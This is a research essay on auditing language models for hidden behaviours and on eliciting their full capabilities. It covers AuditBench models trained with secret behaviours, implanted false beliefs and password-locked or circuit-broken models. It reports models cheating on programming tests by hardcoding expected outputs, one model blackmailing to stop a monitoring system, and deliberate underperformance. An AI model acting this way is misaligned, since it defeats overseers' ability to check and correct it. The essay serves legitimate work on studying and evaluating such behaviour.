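Someone auditing a real model may not know what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the search much more open. They trained versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Some versions learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it.

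Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at that stage, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and those trained on conversations on 9 per cent. A second round of training, in a weaker and a stronger form, made confessions much rarer. Combining the two ways of teaching each behaviour with the two forms of this second round gave 56 models.

An AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, and the investigator could always use ordinary conversation as well.

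| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of three prompting methods, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Varied prompts, model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts, model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts, model continues a reply begun for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that tests models in preset scenarios | 30.9% |
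| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting methods helped only when another model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time and the investigator saw all the results. They added nothing when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. Audits that had the model continue plain text succeeded 87 and 83 per cent of the time in the two groups of these models, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent in the others. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar documents when given text to continue, so this tool may partly be recovering training data. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

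Varied prompts could still make a great difference in a single case. The investigator rarely discovered the model's special treatment of Anthropic researchers through ordinary conversation. When the model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned it.

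Investigators often failed to reach the right conclusion even when good evidence was available, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that investigators never used the basic plain-text tool in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Another was that Petri's summaries distracted them. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

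The investigator also had trouble thinking of the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A reading of its internal values pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A prompt search could have the same problem, since it can elicit a revealing reply whose significance nobody recognizes.

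### False alarms

All these success rates come from models that had something to find. Cywiński and colleagues also read the internal values of the original models, which had no secret. This did not help the auditor guess the user's gender and made it worse at guessing the word, so the earlier gains depended on the secret. However, they report results for the prompting methods only on secret-keeping models. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the original Llama showed each behaviour, but their audit results cover only the 56 modified models.

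A high success rate is not worth much if the method also raises many false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58 per cent of the time. If the audit also flags 30 per cent of the models that have none, the share of flagged models that really have a hidden behaviour is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.58}{0.05 \times 0.58 + 0.95 \times 0.30} = 0.09.$$

More than nine in ten alarms would be false. If the audit flagged only 2 per cent of the models without a hidden behaviour, 60 per cent of alarms would be correct, although the audit would be no better at finding hidden behaviours. The *AuditBench* investigator has to finish with ten guesses, so it cannot report that it found nothing. On an unmodified model all ten could be wrong, and even a successful audit may include nine wrong guesses.

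Some methods encourage false alarms. If a researcher begins a model's reply by announcing a secret, the model is likely to name one even if it has none. Similarly, in *AuditBench*, models whose internal values were altered to make them more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead of the real ones.

A full prompt search would make this worse. Auditors who don't know the secret can't use it as the target, so they might score prompts by how much the replies sound like confessions, which rewards false confessions as much as true ones. The best safeguard is to run the same search, with the same effort, on a similar model that has no secret. If that search produces equally convincing confessions, the suspect model's confessions don't count as evidence. When only two answers are possible, as with the user's gender, an opposite-target control can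 also help.

### Secrets from ordinary training

Implanted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversation. The secret showed up so strongly in the models' internal values that methods for reading those values looked unrealistically good. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated material.

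*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines secrets that the researchers hadn't implanted. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or state falsehoods, but sometimes they answer correctly. The researchers prepared 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. They took the facts from an uncensored OpenAI model and checked them with a Google model.

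The smaller of two Qwen3 models revealed 26 per cent of the facts when asked each question ten times. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73 per cent. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they couldn't have taught the model so many varied facts.

Prompting a model with 16 of its own truthful answers to unrelated questions also made it considerably more honest, and the method worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Much of the improvement appeared even when the examples were random conversations. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a long conversation weakens the effect of the censorship training. If they are right, this is a clear case of eliciting stored knowledge by removing an obstacle.

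Another successful prompt is harder to interpret because it suggests which way the answer should lean. The model continued a plain text that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an unbiased one's, so some of its statements about abuses might be good guesses. Asking about an incident that never happened would be a useful check, much as George Bishop and colleagues asked about the imaginary Public Affairs Act.

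Having the model write as the user worked best on implanted secrets, but it made both Qwen3 models less honest than they were in ordinary conversation. The smaller model wrote user messages too short to contain many facts, and the larger one usually went on to write the assistant's censored reply as well. A method's success on implanted secrets is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on knowledge that a model learned in ordinary training.

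### How deeply models hold implanted facts

A model might also store and use implanted facts differently from ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give Llama false beliefs, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one approach, they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and kept the one that worked best. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true. They also tried editing the weights directly, which worked poorly.

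Both the prompts and the documents made the model use most of the false facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to reason from first principles, or had another model argue with it, the prompted model often abandoned the false fact, but the document-trained model usually defended it unless the claim was absurd. After learning from documents that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the document-trained model used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

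The prompts in this experiment came from a small search and changed the model's answers across a range of tasks. On that evidence alone, the false fact might have looked like a latent belief. Arguing with the model is an easy further test. If the model abandons its answer when challenged, the answer probably depended on the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) show in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that even this test may not be enough. They trained a small Qwen model on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, placing each document after a prompt that stated its fact. Then they put new false facts in the prompt. The trained model acted on these facts without naming the prompt as its source in 86 per cent of replies, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The trained model's internal values showed little sign that it classed the facts as false. It abandoned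 the facts when argued with more often than models trained on documents about those same facts, but less often than the original model.

The prompt supplied all these facts, so it induced the answers, yet many would pass for stored beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version to stop mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores further. They warn that those scores are harder to trust because the training rewarded the behaviour the scores measure.

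A fact that a model stores may still lack some of the effects of a belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) fine-tuned Llama on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then approved of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Next they trained it on programming problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat. Learning to cheat also made it behave worse elsewhere, for instance by using blackmail to stop a monitoring system, which shouldn't have happened if it had really come to regard cheating as harmless. On their combined measure of bad behaviour, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Simply stating in the prompt during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider bad behaviour.

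Jose and Stastny got a different result when the documents created a new association instead of contradicting an old one. Documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views when they learned to cheat. This is reassuring for test models that hold a secret such as the user's gender, which contradicts nothing the model had learned before and so may work much like ordinary knowledge. An implanted behaviour that conflicts with the model's earlier training is a riskier stand-in for one that develops naturally.

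### Reading internal values instead

Reading a model's internal values with a probe avoids the risk that a prompt will supply the answer. But a probe can learn the answers from its training data, as the tests with random labels showed. It can also learn the labellers' beliefs. A probe trained on the vault guards' labels will pick out whatever in the model best predicts the guards' opinions, including their mistakes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the main challenge as finding patterns that still hold for questions people can't check.

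One method that needs no labels looks for a direction in the model's activations that separates contradictory statements, on the theory that one of each pair must be true. But the statements may also differ in other ways. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods on data with prominent features other than truth, which a method can easily find instead.

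Slocum and colleagues faced this uncertainty with implanted facts. An ordinary truth probe classified most of them as true, whether they came from prompts or documents. A probe trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements identified most of the falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones from the documents, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model didn't necessarily disbelieve the facts this probe identified. The probe may have responded to the documents' wording, since they used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

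Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes only on ordinary statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, so the probes could not learn the censored facts. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probes could still help identify false replies about censored subjects, which suggests that the models represented those replies as false. A simpler method, in which the researchers showed a model one of its own replies as though another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, did at least as well. The model's judgments were nearly as good as those of the uncensored OpenAI model.

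Reading a model's internal values still requires a good prompt, because the model may not represent a fact internally until a task depends on it. The best internal method found the secret word 85 per cent of the time when the model was giving hints, but only 4 per cent when it was responding to a direct demand. The model needed the word to give a useful hint but could refuse the demand without using it.

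## Measuring dangerous capabilities with optimized prompts

People who test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, want to know what someone could do with it. Whether an answer came from the model or the prompt therefore matters less to them than to an auditor looking for a secret, who wants to know what the model already contains. If a prompt search finds wording that makes a model break into a computer system, and a criminal could find or copy that wording, the danger is real even if the wording contributed to the model's success.

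If an evaluator's prompt contains a complete plan of attack, the model's success is weak evidence of how much it would help someone who had no plan. The most direct way to measure that help is to have people work with the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, piloted one such method in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them all the harmless task of making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Trials like this take a lot of participants' time, so evaluators often test the model alone, using their own prompt as a substitute for the user's skill.

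### Hints, worked examples and answers

Suppose a model is asked directly for the day of the week on which Albert Einstein was born (14 March 1879, a Friday) and gets it wrong. A prompt search then tests prompts that add some help.

| Type of help | Text added to the prompt | Does it help with other dates? |
|---|---|---|
| Method hint | Count the days from a date whose weekday you know, then divide by seven. | Yes |
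| Worked example | 1 March 2000 was a Wednesday. 1 March 2001 came 365 days later, which is 52 weeks and a day, so it was a Thursday. | Yes |
| Reference table | A calendar of the whole nineteenth century | Yes, within that century |
| Answer | Einstein was born on a Friday. | No |

When the prompt contains the method hint or the worked example, the model still has to do the arithmetic, so a right answer is evidence that it can. If the prompt contains the answer, the model only has to copy it, which testing the prompt on other dates will reveal. The same test doesn't catch a prompt that contains the calendar, because the model can look up any date in the calendar's range without doing the arithmetic.

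*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) draws a similar distinction. It informally defines a model as having a capability if the model performs the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. For translating single French words, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

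Some prompts fall between these cases. A worked example for 13 March 1879 gives the answer away, because the model only has to count one day. A detailed recipe written by an expert may turn a model that fails into one that succeeds. That would show that the model is useful to experts, but not that a beginner could get the same help. How to interpret a test result therefore depends on which users could write the prompt and whether it could spread, because a beginner can copy a recipe that took an expert weeks to find.

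### Too little search and too much

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows under a given test and the best it can do. If $C(e)$ is the model's success rate under a test set-up $e$, and $E$ is the set of all reasonable set-ups, the gap is

$$G = \max_{e \in E} C(e) - C(e_{\text{test}}).$$

A set-up includes more than the prompt. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists carefully written prompts and access to outside tools among the ways to improve a model's performance after training. Nobody can try every set-up, so evaluators can show that the gap between measured and actual capability is at least a certain size, but never that it is zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

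Testing a model with too little effort can greatly understate its abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens a model could use on each task. In its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, about 8 per cent were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a longer exercise, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold underestimate equals about 13 months of progress.

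Extra effort doesn't always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the test stops as only a lower bound. The same rule seems sensible for prompt search, if evaluators track the score on tasks that the search hasn't used.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and found that the most effective way to use inference compute varied by task. No single test procedure will therefore bring out all of a model's capabilities, and trying many is expensive. AISI reports average costs per run from under $1 on easier cyber challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the harder ones. At $100 a run, trying 1,000 prompts once each on a single task would cost $100,000.

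This expense tempts evaluators to search on a small set of tasks and report the best score, which causes the opposite error.

### How a small test inflates the best score

Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of a certain kind of task under every reasonable prompt, so that wording makes no real difference. An evaluator tries $K$ prompts on the same $n$ tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. With 50 tasks, chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If $p$ is the model's true success rate and the scores are independent, the winning score will on average exceed $p$ by at most about

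$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\,\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

The exact averages are a little lower than this formula suggests:

| Prompts tried | Best score on 50 tasks | Best score on 500 tasks | Winner's score on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 51% | 43% | 40% |
| 100 | 58% | 46% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 47% | 40% |

If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 50 per cent, a model with a real success rate of 40 per cent would almost always trigger them when the developer took the best score from 100 prompts on 50 tasks. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their scores aren't independent and the best score is usually less inflated. The inflation disappears only if the prompts succeed on exactly the same tasks.

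As with the coin-tossing prompts, testing the winning prompt on fresh tasks removes the bias but not the luck. On 50 new tasks, the model in this example would still reach 50 per cent about one time in ten, whereas on 500 it almost never would. The tasks are also fresh only for the first test, because if an evaluator dislikes the result, revises the prompt and tests it on the same tasks again, those tasks become part of the search.

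METR (2024) built this separation into its guidelines for evaluators. Evaluators summarize the cause of each failed run, try to fix the causes on a development set, and check whether the fixes carry over to a separate test set. A failure can count as real if, for example, evaluators tried and failed to fix it on the development set, or if it remains after they have addressed the five biggest causes of failure there. METR also tells them to watch for overfitting. This guards against both errors, since evaluators must try hard to fix a failure before attributing it to the model, but can't count fixes that work only on the development set.

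A lucky success is sometimes as dangerous as a reliable one. Someone repairing a faulty program can test each attempted repair until one works. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one working repair 87 per cent of the time. But someone asking for an unfamiliar fact can't tell which of 100 answers is correct. For tasks whose results a user could check, evaluators should therefore report the chance of success within a realistic number of attempts as well as the average success rate.

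### Skills locked behind a password

Evaluators rarely know how well a model could perform, so they can't tell how close a method gets to the model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by hiding skills whose level they already knew. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, mostly by fine-tuning on good answers.

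| Task | Problems | Result of fine-tuning on good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Close to full recovery, with most of the gain from a handful of examples |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Close to full recovery, with most of the gain from a handful of examples |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Fast improvement, but well short of performance with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Close to full recovery, but only after a few hundred examples |

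On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been in the weights. The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuning experiments that needed few parameters or little information. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution.

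Training also restored the skill on problems unlike the examples. Training a model on some branches of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one subject often unlocked other subjects that had different passwords.

Poor examples worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their own hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Without examples, reinforcement learning could still recover most of the skill in writing code and explaining errors by rewarding correct answers. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a model so weak at the subject that it rarely gave a correct answer to reward.

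These experiments provide little evidence about prompt search. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking the models, and they warn that the models are poorly suited to testing such prompts. They also deliberately trained the hidden skill into the models, which may have made it easier to bring out than a skill that goes unused for some other reason. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

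In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger lock and tested prompts on it. They built it with circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it starts to produce a forbidden kind of output. They compared this lock with the ordinary password lock on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems.

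Prompting recovered the hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions, even with the stronger lock. Useful techniques included giving the model worked examples and starting its reply for it, and combining techniques helped. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs, failed. On programming problems, only fine-tuning got past the stronger lock, possibly because a program takes many tokens, any of which the lock can interfere with, while a multiple-choice answer takes a single letter.

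An evaluator who could only send prompts to the circuit-broken model would therefore have wrongly concluded that it couldn't program. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. But someone who can only send prompts can't use a skill that only fine-tuning unlocks. The skill becomes a danger when users can fine-tune the model, or when someone publishes or steals its weights. Evaluators should test a model with the same kind of access that the people they are concerned about will have.

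### When elicitation sets a ceiling on risk

Evaluators can't prove that no better prompt exists, but they can sometimes argue that nobody likely to misuse the model will find one. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security flaws a model could slip into a company's software in a month. The developer then builds a safe task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do.

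For deliberate misuse, this argument holds only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time testers probably have more skill and time than a lone attacker. They can't match everyone in the world who might discover a better technique, but once someone publishes it, the testers can use it too. The ceiling is valid only until methods improve, so the developer has to keep repeating the test. If the weights are already public, the developer can't withdraw the model when a test finds a new danger.

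A harder case is a model that might do harm without anyone asking it to, because some situation in real use could trigger behaviour that no tester's prompt did. The developer then has to list the reasons why a model might do worse in the test than in use. It might refuse harmful requests, for instance, or copy the way a person would do the job when it has a better method of its own. Developers can remove most refusals by testing a version trained to help with everything. Fine-tuning on the task itself can remove other obstacles, but only under certain conditions:

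- The obstacle has to affect the training tasks as well as the test tasks. If a developer splits ten tasks at random into two halves and the model has a problem with just one of them, there is an even chance that training never touches it.
- Training has to reward the model's best work. This fails if human graders can't recognize that work, or if the human examples are worse than what the model could do alone.
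- Training has to succeed with the examples available, which may be few if experts have to write each one.

The last two conditions failed in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. The weak examples from Llama limited the models' performance, and the models produced too few correct answers for reinforcement learning on mathematics to build on. A model might also underperform deliberately, so the developer has to show either that this is unlikely or that training would remove it.

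Tests on locked models can give the argument only limited support. They show whether a method recovers a skill whose level the researchers already know, but not whether it would recover a skill that nobody has ever seen the model use.

### What developers promise and what papers report

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. At least one framework lists prompt optimization as an elicitation method and says that testers should match the resources of likely attackers. This is close to the condition on which the ceiling argument depends for deliberate misuse.

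Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise like this. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. They scored what the documents commit companies to, which may differ from what the companies do. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A promise to elicit capabilities thoroughly would be easier to check if it stated how many prompts the testers would try, how much computing power they would use and whether they would fine-tune the model.

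Published research has a similar problem because it often tests models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared each paper's models with the best public model at the time of testing, using an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the strongest model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

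 In other words, a typical paper tested models that newer or larger ones had already overtaken.

The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The finding that papers leave out set-up details is firmer. Only 21 per cent of the full papers on models that can reason before answering reported whether reasoning was on. Yet about half of the abstracts included conclusions about "AI" in general.

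Gringras and Salahshoor calculate how small shortfalls in a test can compound. If nine aspects of the test, such as the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, each preserve 90 per cent of a model's performance, and their effects multiply, only 39 per cent is left. They acknowledge that real effects interact and can compensate for one another, and that an outdated test isn't necessarily wrong, since the best model might have failed too.

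### Evaluations in late 2026

Models are improving so quickly that even careful measurements go out of date within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates of the longest tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The update also adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

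Evaluators can also disagree about what the evidence means for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a model is that close to a threshold, a modest elicitation gap or a modestly inflated score could change the conclusion.

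Tasks that call for judgment are harder still. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A better prompt might produce a useful design, but searching for one involves scoring every prompt tried. A METR researcher would have to read and assess at least one design per prompt, or at least 1,000 designs for 1,000 prompts.

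## Auditing a model's stated values

Opinions are the hardest case for prompt search because there is no correct answer to check them against, and even a short prompt can supply an opinion. One search may find a prompt that makes a model agree with a statement while another finds a prompt that makes the same model disagree, and both results can hold up on held-out wordings. Most auditors therefore use ordinary questionnaires. But the questions are also prompts, and their wording can push a model towards an answer even if nobody optimized it to do so.

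### Survey questions put to models

In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for the response biases that split-ballot experiments had found in people. The models mostly failed to show the human pattern, and they also reacted to changes that people ignore, such as typing errors. In 2024 Röttger and colleagues examined the use of the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social scale. *PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) reports that Röttger's team found some early models picked one of the offered answers at least 75 per cent of the time, while the GPT-4 models did so at most 20 per cent of the time. Some of the team's prompts warned that the user would lose a job if the model did not pick an answer. ELLIS's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* reports that the answers of 43 models to an American census survey depended heavily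 on the order and labels of the options.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models. It asked each question in its original form and in 11 altered forms, 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 interviews. Every model chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, with increases ranging from 5 per cent to more than 2,000 per cent. People do this when they hear the options, but not usually when they read them in a written list, as the models did.

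Larger models gave steadier answers. When the order of the options was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers on 69 per cent of questions, while the smallest Llama model never did. But random answering also lowers this percentage. If a model chooses at random between two equally likely answers, two sets of 25 runs with an identical prompt will produce the same totals only 11 per cent of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models answered more randomly, so some of their apparent sensitivity to wording may be noise. To separate sensitivity from noise, researchers have to repeat the original question unchanged.

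### Asking the same question again

Gan, Dong and Li (2026) ran this comparison in *BiAxisBias*. They gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 200 statements expressing stereotypes and asked for a yes or no in five equivalent wordings, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer differed across the five wordings in 17.1 per cent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

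For 40 of the statements, they also sent each model the same prompt three times. An answer has more chances to change across five wordings than across three repeats, so they compared the repeats with every set of three wordings.

| Three questions asked | Combinations in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Three different wordings | 10.5% on average (8.4–12.5%, depending on the wordings) |
| One wording, repeated | 6.25% (20 of 320) |

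Gan and colleagues set the models to minimize randomness, yet repeating a prompt still caused about three-fifths as much change as rewording it. Researchers who didn't repeat prompts would have attributed all of the change to wording.

Rewording changed more answers than repetition did, by 4.25 percentage points. Resampling the 320 combinations of model and statement gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.97 to 7.47 points, which excludes zero. But this treats the combinations as independent, and wording may affect a model's answers to different statements in similar ways. Resampling whole models instead gives an interval of −0.53 to 8.97 points, and resampling both models and statements gives −2.38 to 11.06, both of which include zero. The results therefore support the claim that rewording changed more answers than repetition across these eight models taken together, but they don't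 establish that this would hold for other models, or even for each of these eight. The difference for individual models ranged from −8.25 points, meaning that repetition changed more answers, to 15 points.

A model's overall score, the share of stereotypes it endorsed, also varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings, though the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. The ranking changed more when Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models changing places at least once.

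An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between trying more wordings and repeating each one more often. If an auditor uses $M$ wordings and repeats each one $R$ times, the variance of the average answer is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{MR},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between repeats. Suppose both equal 1 and the auditor can afford 100 questions. Five wordings with 20 repeats each give a variance of 0.21, while 20 wordings with five repeats each give 0.06. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, likewise found that extra wordings were worth more than extra repeats when models played shoppers choosing between sneakers and boots.

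Helm and Priebe also showed how badly a standard statistical test can fail here. They split 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the simulated shoppers preferred either half. There was no real preference to find, so the test should have reported one only 5 per cent of the time, but in some set-ups it reported one more than 80 per cent of the time. A paraphrase that sways one simulated shopper tends to sway the others too, so fifty shoppers provide much less evidence than fifty independent people would. Their own test avoids the problem by treating each wording, not each shopper, as one observation.

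### Agreement and the word "yes"

Many audits ask yes/no questions, so a tendency to agree can look like an opinion. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. The models answered each question in a neutral form and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models favoured "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

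Braun's own counts suggest a different conclusion. A consistent model would say "yes" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" versions of each question, so its yeses across the two versions of the 3,394 English questions should total 3,394.

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
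| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, as people do, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Braun reached the opposite result by comparing the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" version with the number of answers to the neutral version that called the clause void. Answering "no" to the "disagree" version means that the clause is valid.

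Even a correct count can't show why a model says "yes" too often. The model may favour the word itself, the option printed first, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice someone for the greater good. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models with various reasoning settings.

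The basic comparison uses two versions of a question that differ in one respect. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the sacrifice when "yes" expresses endorsement, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad \text{pull towards "yes"} = p_+ - p_-.$$

If a model endorses the sacrifice 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, its stance is 0.4 in favour and its pull towards "yes" is also 0.4. Huang then varied the order of the options to separate the effect of the word from that of its position, and replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B to isolate the pull towards affirming. In the table, negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", towards the option printed last, or towards rejecting the proposition. The largest possible pull is 1.

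| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of flipping the question | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to its position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull towards affirming, measured separately | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Luna had the strongest tendency of any model to affirm whatever it was asked, and that tendency persisted when Huang changed the labels. An audit that only flipped the question would miss this and rate Luna among the steadiest models, with Sonnet 4.5 the least steady. More reasoning reduced the tendency from 0.42 to 0.22 but hardly changed the effect of flipping the question, so the audit would miss that improvement too.

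These pulls mattered most on dilemmas where a model was undecided. Huang measured each model's stance $\theta$ separately, using 24 kinds of rating question, and modelled its yes/no answers as

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

where $m$ is the push from the wording and $s$ is small for a decisive model. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.3. If the model is evenly torn, with $\theta = 0$, changing the wording moves its answer by 46 percentage points. If $\theta = 0.9$, the same change moves it by only 10. Zaller and Feldman's theory makes a similar prediction about people with evenly balanced considerations. A prompt search is in effect looking for a wording with a very large $m$, and it needs a larger one to reverse a firm stance.

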